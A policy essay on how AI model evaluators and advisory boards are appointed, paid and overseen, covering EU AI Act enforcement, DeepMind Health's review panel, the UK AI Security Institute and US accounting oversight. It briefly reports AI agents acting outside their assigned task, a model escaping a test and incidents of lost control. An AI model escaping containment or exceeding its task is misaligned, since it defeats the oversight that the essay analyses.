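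Under Kalkar and colleagues' design, the evaluator would have listed the logs in its plan before the work began, and the designation body would have judged whether the request was proportionate. A developer that objected would have to propose an alternative, such as letting the evaluator search the logs inside a secure system that prevents copying. If they couldn't agree, an arbitration authority would make a final and binding decision. If the developer still withheld the logs, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the developer couldn't pass the evaluation by refusing access. The developer would also have no say in choosing the next evaluator.

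This is clearly better for the evaluator, but the design doesn't specify who would appoint the arbitrators or how quickly they would have to rule. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases at about two months, so a newer model could replace the disputed one before a slow arbitration ends. A developer that held back data could also leave its evaluator unpaid for months, because one of the suggested payment milestones is the completion of data collection. To prevent this, a recorded refusal to provide data ought to count as completion.

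### Too few evaluators, immature methods and political control

Compulsory evaluation would need more evaluators than there are. Leicht considers METR the closest to being able to do the whole job, with Apollo some way behind, and warns against relying on a single evaluator. Strict conflict-of-interest rules make the shortage worse. The federal bills would too, because they would require two assessments a year, compared with one in Illinois.

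A guaranteed market should attract new firms, and Leicht expects official recognition to help evaluators recruit researchers who would otherwise join an AI laboratory. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their proposed fund on training and new entrants. Illinois also gives developers until 2028, and ordinary auditors can learn to check whether a company followed its own procedures. The shortage of evaluators will probably last longest for hard technical questions, such as whether a model could deceive its developers, because very few people can answer them.

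Official approval could also make weak tests look stronger than they are. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that the field is "still the Wild West", with no firm standard for what counts as sufficient testing. California's agency will have to post a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, but a company with a favourable report from a state-designated evaluator is unlikely to draw attention to that notice.

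Waiting for better methods also has a drawback, since developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. Brown himself would build accreditation first, because clients can't tell which firms can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a compromise: start with the questions that evaluators can already answer reliably, add others as methods improve, and require evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists. Limiting each designation to one kind of work makes this easier, because the public body can leave out fields where nobody yet knows how to test.

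Political control is a harder problem. Leicht describes CAISI as "embattled" by the politics of the Commerce Department and doubts that it has the administration's full trust. Under either federal bill, an administration that disliked an evaluator's findings could try to revoke its licence and so deprive it of its main market. Evaluators would therefore have reason to please officials as well as developers.

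Kalkar and colleagues suggest that a private designation body might be better protected from changes of government, budget restrictions and public-sector pay limits. That would help, but someone would still have to appoint its board, and the legislature that made its fees compulsory could repeal them. A private body might also be easier for the industry to influence. Leicht wants evaluators that could work for whichever department ends up in charge of AI. He accepts that the government would still need some capacity to oversee them, but thinks this would be easier than overseeing the training of frontier models.

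Having several designating authorities would give evaluators some protection, because an evaluator that lost its standing with one could still work under another. The Great American AI Act would weaken that protection by overriding some state AI laws. Illinois takes a more careful approach, letting developers comply through a federal audit scheme only if the state's emergency management agency finds that scheme at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

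## Evaluators appointed by the European Commission

In California and Illinois, the developer hires the evaluator, but under the EU's AI Act the European Commission can hire one itself and order the developer to give the evaluator access to its model. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules took effect in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone under them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

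An evaluator that the Commission hires doesn't need to worry about whether the developer will invite it back. But it has a reason to please the Commission, which has to judge work that it commissioned.

### Access by order

The legal text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 92* gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. The Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying with the Act. It may also do so to investigate "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers associated with the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of scientists. The Office must first consult a board of member state representatives, but it doesn't need their consent.

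The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets out what access evaluators can get. The Commission can demand access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the infrastructure that runs it, along with every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what the evaluators were doing. METR has roughly an employee's access at Anthropic, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

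Neither text gives evaluators a right to interview staff in private, which was one of METR's conditions in October. Embedded evaluators learn partly from conversation, so a Commission evaluator with full access to the model could still know less than METR about how a company makes decisions.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Illinois's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. In urgent cases the Commission can also keep a model off the EU market before opening formal proceedings, if it has preliminary evidence of an infringement.

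### Choosing and removing experts

The Commission can find experts through an open call, through ordinary public procurement or by appointing members of the scientific panel directly. The experts must be independent of every AI provider. To judge their independence, the Commission considers shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

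These are factors to weigh, and none automatically disqualifies an expert. The Commission would lose many of the most experienced evaluators, including SecureBio, if it excluded everyone with a recent contract, but giving contracts little weight could leave an evaluator judging its own client's product. The July rules don't require the Commission to publish its reasoning, so outsiders may not learn how it chose.

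A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria. This high threshold makes it harder for developers to have critics removed. The other listed grounds for ending an appointment are serious doubts about independence and failure to protect confidential information.

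The criteria include the ability to work accurately, so poor work is a listed ground, but only if the developer proves it. Developers have much more reason to expose an evaluator for exaggerating a danger than for missing one. The Commission could presumably write its own quality requirements into a contract. It would also need to add rules on containment, because the regulation's security provisions protect developers' secrets and would not have stopped a model from escaping a test like Irregular's.

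Proceedings over a fine are also more likely to expose errors that hurt the developer than errors that favour it. The developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. They would be paid to find mistakes in a damaging evaluation. If an evaluator wrongly found a model safe, there would probably be no proceedings in which anyone could challenge the result.

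The experts are also bound by professional secrecy, so they can't publish a report that the Commission decides to shelve. Political pressure could tempt the Commission to do so. Soares reports that after the EU announced an €890 million fine on Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

### The scientific panel

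The AI Office also takes advice from a scientific panel of 60 experts. The panel's most important power is to issue a "qualified alert" about a model, which a majority of its members must vote for. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) doesn't require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert that a model may be dangerous. But if a third of the panel's members support a request for information from a developer and the AI Office refuses, it must explain why. It must also report regularly to the member states' board on such requests. The Commission could easily correct this inconsistency by requiring the AI Office to give reasons for closing alerts too.

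The panel depends on the Commission in other ways. The Commission selects its members for renewable two-year terms and appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation. The AI Office helps run the secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so work on an unwelcome alert would probably be unpaid.

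The Commission loosened the panel's conflict rules before adopting them. According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), the draft required experts to have no conflicts of interest, while the final version requires independence from AI providers. Members may not work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must also declare other relevant interests, including those of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

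The ban on contracts applies to the member personally, and the regulation doesn't expressly extend it to the member's employer. The European Commission's list of members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, whose staff are to work inside OpenAI, and Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the nonprofit FAR.AI, which has a contract with the AI Office. A panel without people like them would know much less about testing models. The Commission can keep a member with a conflict of interest off a task, but the whole panel votes on alerts, so its rules of procedure should specify when members must abstain.

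Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, may also have overlapping roles. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that he has become Lead Scientific Adviser, a post within the AI Office. In early November the Commission still listed him as a panel member. If he holds both positions, he belongs to the office and to the panel that is supposed to advise it independently.

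Applications to join the panel closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, two months before enforcement began, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and on whether people can still monitor how models reason. The Commission's page mentioned no alert as of early November, but this is weak evidence that the panel hasn't issued one, because the secretariat doesn't have to publish alerts.

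### The AI Office's contractors

The AI Office buys much of its testing expertise. In 2025 it issued a tender worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, part of the EU budget. Developers therefore have no say over payment.

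The tender had six parts, called lots. Five covered different risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth was for software and cloud computing to test AI agents.

The European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes the contractors' work on the five risks. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and what level of risk should raise concern. They then build new tests, adapt public ones, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They regularly brief the AI Office on new models and incidents, and run complex evaluations on request. These can include "uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

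The new tests are to be private to the Commission. That makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding their flaws. The AI Office could reduce this problem by having one contractor repeat another's tests under the same confidentiality rules.

FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it leads the weapons work, with partners including SecureBio and the nonprofit SaferAI. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) that it had won the sociotechnical work, which runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Its collaborators include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford.

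Some contractors have also worked for organisations with a stake in the results. FAR.AI has attacked GPT-5's safeguards to look for weaknesses, according to *From Discovery to Deployment*, and SecureBio had an earlier contract with the US government's CAISI. Experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model must pass its independence test. A contractor that only builds a test for AI Office staff to run might not have to, even though the test's design can decide the result.

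Contractors paid by a regulator may also have an interest in more regulation. Before enforcement began, SaferAI, a Commission contractor, helped organise a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers with "confidence and resolve". SaferAI could benefit if the Commission ordered more evaluations, but the letter also suggests that it is willing to criticise its client in public.

### Evaluators chosen by developers

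Developers will continue to choose most of their own evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, commits its signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. An evaluator qualifies if it has expertise in the risk, has experience testing models, keeps information secure and agrees to protect commercial secrets.

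A developer can skip the outside test in two cases. The first is when the new model is about as safe as, or safer than, one whose risks it has already assessed. The second is when it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception could matter a lot in such a small field. An honest search would have to begin well before evaluators usually get notice of a release. But the developer judges whether an evaluator is qualified, and no public authority has to approve its choice, though the AI Office can ask questions afterwards. On 29 August 2026 the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, and one set covered independent external evaluations, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s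 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code and that Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still obey the Act, but it has not made the code's commitment to use outside evaluators.

The Act has stricter rules for the certifiers of some "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain medical devices. These certifiers, called notified bodies, are usually private companies. A national authority designates them, monitors them and can suspend or remove them, much as California plans to do with its independent verification organizations. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body. According to Verdict, most of the high-risk rules start in December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start in August 2028.

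The power to remove a certifier doesn't help if nobody notices that it has missed a problem. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act if they saw evidence that a device might break the rules. A certifier could therefore meet its legal duties and still miss a fraud that invoices for silicone might have exposed.

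| Question | Commission evaluation | Evaluation under the code | Notified body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | The Commission | The developer | The manufacturer, from bodies that a national authority has designated |
| Who pays? | The EU budget | The code doesn't specify | The manufacturer |
| Who sets the scope? | The Commission | The developer and the evaluator, for the risks the code covers | The law |
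| Who receives the report? | The Commission | The developer, which includes available reports in its own report to the AI Office | The manufacturer; authorities can ask for information |
| Who may publish? | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Confidentiality rules limit publication |
| Who may sanction? | The Commission can fine the developer or end the expert's appointment | The Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act; nobody can remove the evaluator | The national authority can suspend or remove the body |

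### How much testing the regulator should do itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine auditing systems, mostly in the United States, to work out which AI evaluations governments should carry out themselves. Public bodies did much of the auditing in aviation safety and nuclear plant cybersecurity, while private firms did most of it for radio devices and company accounts. Public bodies tended to be more involved where the possible harm was severe or uncertain, the information was sensitive, and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies.

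Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps. A government first uses those features of the risk and the information to judge how critical an audit is. It then asks who has, or could efficiently acquire, the staff, expertise and access to do the work. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that best fits both answers. A very critical audit needs an independent auditor even if a private firm could do it faster.

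For AI, they therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in tests of critical risks that need sensitive information or access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could review a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard tests that only require asking the model questions. A public body would accredit those firms and penalise bad work.

The AI Act provides the access that this plan needs, but staffing is harder. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body would need hundreds of auditing staff for a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and up to a dozen people to gather evidence on a single threat. The AI Office's contracts come to roughly €3 million a year if all six last three years. At €100,000 to €150,000 per person per year, that would pay for 20 to 30 specialists, enough to examine about two threats at a time.

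The panel adds expertise, but its members have other jobs. The AI Office's own staff would have to do most of the remaining work, or the Commission would have to pay outside specialists to do more of it. Paying specialists would fit the plan, since Stein and colleagues accept specialists appointed by a public body for the most critical audits. The AI Office would still need enough technical staff to recognise a bad test. More than 70% of the people on the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams are technical specialists.

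Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of hundreds of staff should be treated with caution. They scaled it from other industries, and an industry's size doesn't necessarily determine how many audits it needs. Their study also describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well the auditing works, so heavy public involvement in nuclear cybersecurity doesn't prove that the same approach would make AI evaluations more accurate.

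Experience in other industries gives the Commission a reason to do some difficult evaluations itself. In several industries, including aviation and health care, public bodies learned from continued access to companies' information and could then write more standardised guidelines. Over time, private auditors took over some of the work. A regulator that only reads contractors' reports would learn more slowly what makes a good test.

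Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably "set the tone for years". Four months in, the Commission has sent developers formal questions but is not known to have evaluated a model under Article 92.

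## Advisory boards at AI companies and in government

The EU's scientific panel exists because a law requires it. Other AI advisory boards have had a weaker basis, because the company or government that set them up by announcement could close them the same way. One of the most open of these boards scrutinised DeepMind Health, the health unit of a British company, and lasted about two and a half years.

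### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 and announced a panel of outside reviewers at the same time. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted hospital staff to patients with signs of acute kidney injury. Streams did not yet use AI, but it used patient records from the National Health Service (NHS), and many people disliked the idea of a Google company having access to them.

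Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, personally picked the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel. The panel's first report (2017) stated that none of them had worked with him and that many had never met him. The members elected Julian Huppert as chair and insisted that every member declare their interests.

According to Huppert's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, DeepMind's reviewers could look into anything they liked and see any information they wanted except confidential patient data. They signed no confidentiality agreements. Their only real obligation was to publish an annual report, and DeepMind had no say in what they wrote. By contrast, METR has to accept some redactions at Anthropic.

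DeepMind gave the panel a notional budget of £50,000 a year for travel, a secretariat and commissioned work. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. The reviewers were unpaid, to signal their independence, but they soon found the workload hard to sustain, especially for members whose employers would not donate their time.

The reviewers on DeepMind Health's Independent Review Panel considered being paid by DeepMind, being paid by a foundation, having DeepMind donate to charity on their behalf, or continuing unpaid. Payment by a foundation would have made them more independent, but they thought people might ask why a third party should save DeepMind money. Charitable donations would have limited the panel to people who could afford to work for nothing. The reviewers chose payment by DeepMind and later reported an agreed honorarium of £6,157 a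 year each (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). The total for nine reviewers, about £55,000, was more than the panel's original budget, but each payment was hardly large enough to sway a prominent person's judgment.

Other changes agreed in 2018 gave DeepMind slightly more control. The panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision. Reviewers would serve for one year at first and usually for no more than three in total, so a reviewer who wanted to stay had some reason not to annoy the company. They would also give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond, though it still had no right to stop publication.

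### What the reviewers investigated

The panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical protection of the data centre, and published the firm's report in full. The firm found a few faults, none of them serious. Huppert asked Microsoft's health business whether it would consider a similar audit, and the business said it didn't need one because it knew its software was secure.

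The panel was less thorough in checking the repairs. DeepMind replied that its design already guarded against the three faults, but that it was making further changes. Some of those changes were finished, others were planned, and one was waiting for another organisation to update its software. The panel concluded that DeepMind had dealt with the faults and that a second audit that year was unnecessary. This was reasonable for minor faults, but the panel relied largely on the company's own account of what it had fixed.

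The panel also paid a lawyer to examine DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free, the London hospital trust that first used Streams. Critics had complained that DeepMind had more control over patient data than the law allowed. The lawyer concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a "data processor", handling the data on the trust's behalf, and had not broken the law.

The Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, had been investigating the same agreement for over a year and reached the same view of DeepMind's role as the panel, whose advice could have raised doubts because DeepMind was paying for it. She found that the Royal Free had broken data protection law when it supplied patient details for testing the app. Few advisory boards have their work checked so usefully. The regulator also obtained formal undertakings from the hospital, which the panel had no power to do.

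DeepMind accepted some blame anyway, saying it had underestimated both the NHS's rules on patient data and people's fears about a well-known technology company working in health. "We got that wrong and we need to do better," it wrote.

### Which recommendations DeepMind followed

No law required DeepMind to answer the panel, but it did so publicly, and the second report describes how it responded to many of the recommendations in the first. The biggest change was in its work with patients and the public, which the panel had complained in 2017 was too limited. Over the following year the unit held events, recruited more than 50 patients and carers to an online user group, and drew up a set of values with them. Simon Denegri, an expert on public involvement whom the panel commissioned to review this work, thought DeepMind was now ahead of others in its field. The panel agreed, but noted that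 DeepMind had no cohesive plan for following up its priorities and that members of the user group were not always sure of their role.

The panel had also asked for a firm policy of publishing all future contracts with public bodies, with few or no redactions. DeepMind published its new agreements with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil and said it would keep suggesting that its partners publish theirs, which was progress but fell short of a firm policy. On safety, a specialist consultancy hired by the panel had warned that staff who received too many alerts might start ignoring them. By 2018 DeepMind was working on a way for staff to subscribe only to alerts relevant to their jobs.

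These changes took time and money and came after the panel's first report, so they are fairly good evidence that the panel had some effect. It was not the only influence, because the press and the Information Commissioner were also pressing DeepMind on patient data then.

The panel had much less success with DeepMind's relationship to Google. In 2017 it brought up the public's suspicion that patient data could be shared with Google. A year later it found that DeepMind's public communications still had a "very notable gap" on the subject.

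The reviewers were also poorly placed to investigate that relationship. Huppert writes that they could not be told what was happening at the level of Alphabet, Google's parent company, because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. The decision that ended DeepMind Health concerned its place within Alphabet, the subject the panel could learn least about. METR, by contrast, has given up some freedom to publish in return for access. For a board concerned mainly with a small unit's conduct, the freedom to speak may matter more than access.

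### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, five months after the second report, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the team behind the app would join Google and presented the move as a chance to use Google's scale to reach patients around the world. Research Professional News reported that the panel would be wound up as a result. BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data* explained that the panel had been a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a British entity, and DeepMind Health would soon no longer be one.

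There are some signs of a quarrel. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that panel members questioned their access to information, the power of their recommendations and DeepMind's ability to stay independent of Google. But Huppert attributes the panel's disbanding to an internal reorganisation. His account deserves some weight because he had no confidentiality agreement and is frank about the panel's other failings.

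A reorganisation explains why that panel ended, but not why nothing replaced it. DeepMind's health research returned to the main company and the applied work went to Google Health. According to Huppert, neither adopted an equivalent arrangement. Google had discussed restructuring the panel, so it had at least considered keeping something similar. The panel had just written 12 principles for health technology companies, ranging from privacy to fair profits, and planned to judge DeepMind Health against them every year. It is not known to have published another annual report.

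Huppert calls the experiment "excellent" but its results a "mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health operated but did not convince the public that the company was trustworthy. Journalists were used to independent reports that had been cleaned up before release, so they sometimes treated the panel's criticisms as hints of something much worse. He also thinks the panel needed more time and a higher profile, and accepts that the public had no obvious reason to trust nine people chosen by the company. He wanted stronger laws as well, with panels like his encouraging companies to do more than the legal minimum.

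### Boards that fail in public and boards that work quietly

In April 2019 Google cancelled another board, its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, after criticism of some of its appointees. The public argument made that board easy to find in the news, but a board that persuades a company to drop a bad idea before anyone hears of it will leave almost no public trace. In 2018 the DeepMind reviewers knew of only one body similar to their own, the Guardian Council at Yoti, which gets far less attention in discussions of AI oversight than Google's cancelled council.

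Any list of known boards therefore probably overrepresents failures. But a lack of public attention is poor evidence that a board is working well, because idle boards attract little attention too. Minutes, terms of reference and published advice help outsiders distinguish effective boards from idle ones, but there are almost none for the most prominent British government board in this field.

### The UK Taskforce's advisory board

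The UK AISI began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team inside the government's technology department. In its first progress report, on 7 September 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of an expert advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in deep learning
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC)
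- Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, who was also the Prime Minister's joint representative for that year's AI Safety Summit

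The board's mandate was vague. BusinessCloud reported that members would share evidence-based advice in their areas of expertise. The announcement gave the board no budget, meeting schedule or right to publish, and did not require the Taskforce to respond to its advice.

The advisory board's members were better suited to giving expert advice than to acting as an independent check. Four of the seven held government posts, including all three national security officials. These four could help the Taskforce understand secret intelligence and get things done in government, but the Taskforce was part of the government that employed them.

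Christiano's position was also awkward because the same progress report announced a partnership with ARC Evals, which was then part of the centre he had co-founded and later became METR. The Taskforce said that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, which may have been enough. But Christiano, the member who knew most about evaluating models, would have needed to stand aside if anyone had asked the board to judge the Taskforce's outside evaluators.

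In November 2023 the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* confirmed that the board would advise the new organisation. In June 2026 the institute's website still mentioned an advisory board of "national security and machine learning leaders such as Yoshua Bengio". The government is not known to have published the board's minutes, terms of reference or advice.

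The board may meet regularly and give excellent advice in private, or it could have stopped meeting years ago without anyone outside noticing. There are good reasons to keep some discussions secret, since much of AISI's work concerns weapons and hacking. But the government could publish a current list of members and the dates of their meetings without revealing anything sensitive, and this would show whether the board is still active.

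An up-to-date list has become more important since Clifford took a job at Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. The House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September from the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, described the job as a global lobbying role. Clifford planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency, and Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Her letter doesn't mention AISI's board, and it is unclear whether he was still on it. If he was, he should have left when he took the job, because he would have been advising the evaluator while working for a company it evaluates.

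### A board that published its minutes

The British government had another AI advisory board that was much more open and whose minutes were public. It advised the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government unit that promoted responsible use of data and AI. The minutes for 5 September 2023 list seven members in attendance, and the interim chair, Neil Lawrence, noted that it was the board's last meeting (Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, 2023). The board closed on 9 September, two days after the Taskforce named its own advisers.

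The timing may be a coincidence, but Lawrence told The Record that he had "strong suspicions" about the closure and that nobody had discussed it with him beforehand. Another member complained that central government had made little use of one of the centre's most mature projects, a standard for telling people which algorithms officials use in decisions that affect them. The member was surprised that the government's policy paper on AI had not promoted the standard.

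Publishing minutes did not prevent the board's closure, and its members had no power to keep it open. The minutes do record who attended and when the board ended, so outsiders can be certain that it closed, whereas nobody outside government can be as certain about the status of AISI's board.

### Who oversees AISI

Ministers are AISI's main overseers. A minister's written answer to a question in Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Camrose, 2024), stated that the institute reported directly to the technology secretary, who would update Parliament. In July 2026 the government decided to abolish the technology secretary's department and move AI policy and dealings with AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister, according to *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (MLex, 2026). AISI survived this reorganisation, whereas an earlier one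 had ended DeepMind's panel. AISI also has access to the top of government, and on 30 November its directors published a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

Ministers can give AISI orders and cut its funding of £66 million a year, so their oversight is directive. It was designed more to control public spending than to check technical work. When the Taskforce was set up, the department's top civil servant was responsible for its accounts, and the Treasury's usual controls applied. Such controls can establish whether AISI paid a contractor properly, but not whether the contractor's test measured what it was supposed to. AISI also gives out more than £15 million in research grants. No outside body is known to be responsible for checking the technical quality of work by its contractors and grant holders.

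AISI's own technical staff are probably the best check on contractors' work, since there are more than 100 of them, but they cannot provide an outside check on AISI itself. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helped AISI strengthen its controls, but only after AI agents had acted outside their assigned task in July.

The government has since added the post of vice-chair at AISI. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced in September that Leung would also be security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, which has a different purpose from the 2023 body of almost the same name. Leung had been AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She knows the institute's work unusually well, but she is not an independent judge of it because she helped run it.

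Parliament can question AISI in public, but it has had difficulty arranging to do so. On 7 September, Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer the committee's July request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when Parliament would be in recess (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He wrote that this was no way for a public institution to work with Parliament, and asked for a new date. The delay doesn't suggest that AISI was hiding a problem, since the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and jobs and was not investigating AISI's tests. But Parliament is unlikely to notice a flawed evaluation if it struggles even to arrange a meeting with AISI.

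The developers have a more immediate influence on AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, judge AISI highly effective and credit its tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But they warn that its access to unreleased models depends on the developers' goodwill and has been under threat. An active advisory board could record whether that dependence ever affected what AISI tested or published.

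| Question | DeepMind Health's reviewers | UK Taskforce's advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| What created it? | A company decision in 2016 | A government announcement in September 2023 |
| Who appointed its members? | Suleyman at first; under the 2018 terms, DeepMind made the final decision | The government |
| Who paid? | DeepMind, with a notional £50,000 a year and later an honorarium | No budget announced |
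| Who set the scope? | The reviewers | The government, in general terms |
| Who received its advice? | DeepMind and the public | The Taskforce, then AISI |
| Who could publish? | The reviewers, with notice to DeepMind for anything outside the annual report | Not specified |
| Who could sanction? | Nobody on the panel | Nobody on the board |
| Last known activity | Annual report of June 2018 | AISI still mentioned a board in June 2026 |
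| Why did it end? | The health unit moved to Google | No closure announced |

### Binding and advisory powers at Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has more power than either of these boards, but in a narrower field. It reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post on its platforms, and doesn't evaluate the safety of AI models. Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether to restore or remove individual posts, but can reject its recommendations on wider policies.

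Restoring one post is easy for Meta, while changing a policy can affect millions of posts and require new software or staff. Meta would probably follow more of the rulings than the recommendations even if both were advisory, so the difference in how often it follows them doesn't measure the effect of binding power. A fairer test would compare rulings and recommendations that are about equally hard for Meta to carry out. Someone other than Meta would also need to check the results, since a company can describe a recommendation as implemented after making only part of the change.

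Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, which protects money already handed over if the company dislikes a ruling or reorganises a department. DeepMind's reviewers had only a budget that the company had agreed to provide. A trust could have paid for a final public report on what happened to the patient data and the promises made about it, though it would not have kept the reviewers inside DeepMind Health after the unit moved. The money in a trust still runs out eventually, and Meta decides whether to add more.

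## Oversight of accountants before and after 2002

From 1977, the Public Oversight Board (POB) oversaw the firms that audited the accounts public companies in the United States published for investors. Those firms funded the POB themselves, without a trust like the one behind Meta's Oversight Board. In 2000 they refused to fund an inquiry into their own conflicts of interest, and in 2002 the POB dissolved itself.

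Later that year Congress created an overseer that could inspect and punish audit firms. Accounting is the closest precedent for AI evaluation because the same profession, doing much the same work, went from advisory to directive oversight within a few months.

### The Public Oversight Board and peer review

The Public Oversight Board (POB) had its origins in the 1970s, when the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt and senators learned that American companies had hidden bribes to foreign officials from their auditors. Charles Bowsher, the POB's last chairman, told the Senate in March 2002 that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's trade association, then set up its own system of regulation as an alternative to legislation. The AICPA consulted the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock markets, when it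 set up the system.

The system relied on peer review. Every three years, each firm that audited public companies hired another accounting firm to examine its quality controls and a sample of its audits. The reviewer issued a clean, modified or adverse opinion, which the AICPA put in a public file. According to the Public Oversight Board's *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), about 1,200 firms belonged to the scheme and audited some 17,000 companies. A clean opinion applied to a firm's controls and gave no assurance about any particular audit.

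The POB had five members, who in 2001 included a former SEC commissioner and the heads of large companies. The board appointed its own members and staff and set its own budget, which formally gave it considerable independence. Two members had been partners in large audit firms, Bowsher at Arthur Andersen until 1981 and the vice-chairman, Donald Kirk, at Price Waterhouse until 1973. Kirk was the POB's liaison for the 2000 peer review of PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), the successor to Price Waterhouse. A tie that old is weak evidence of bias, but another member could have been the liaison.

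The POB's staff checked every peer review to some degree. In the 2000–2001 cycle they visited 48 firms while the reviewers were at work, read all the reviewers' papers for another 99, and did a lighter check on 221. During the visits they often also read the original audit papers. No one currently rechecks AI evaluators' work this closely.

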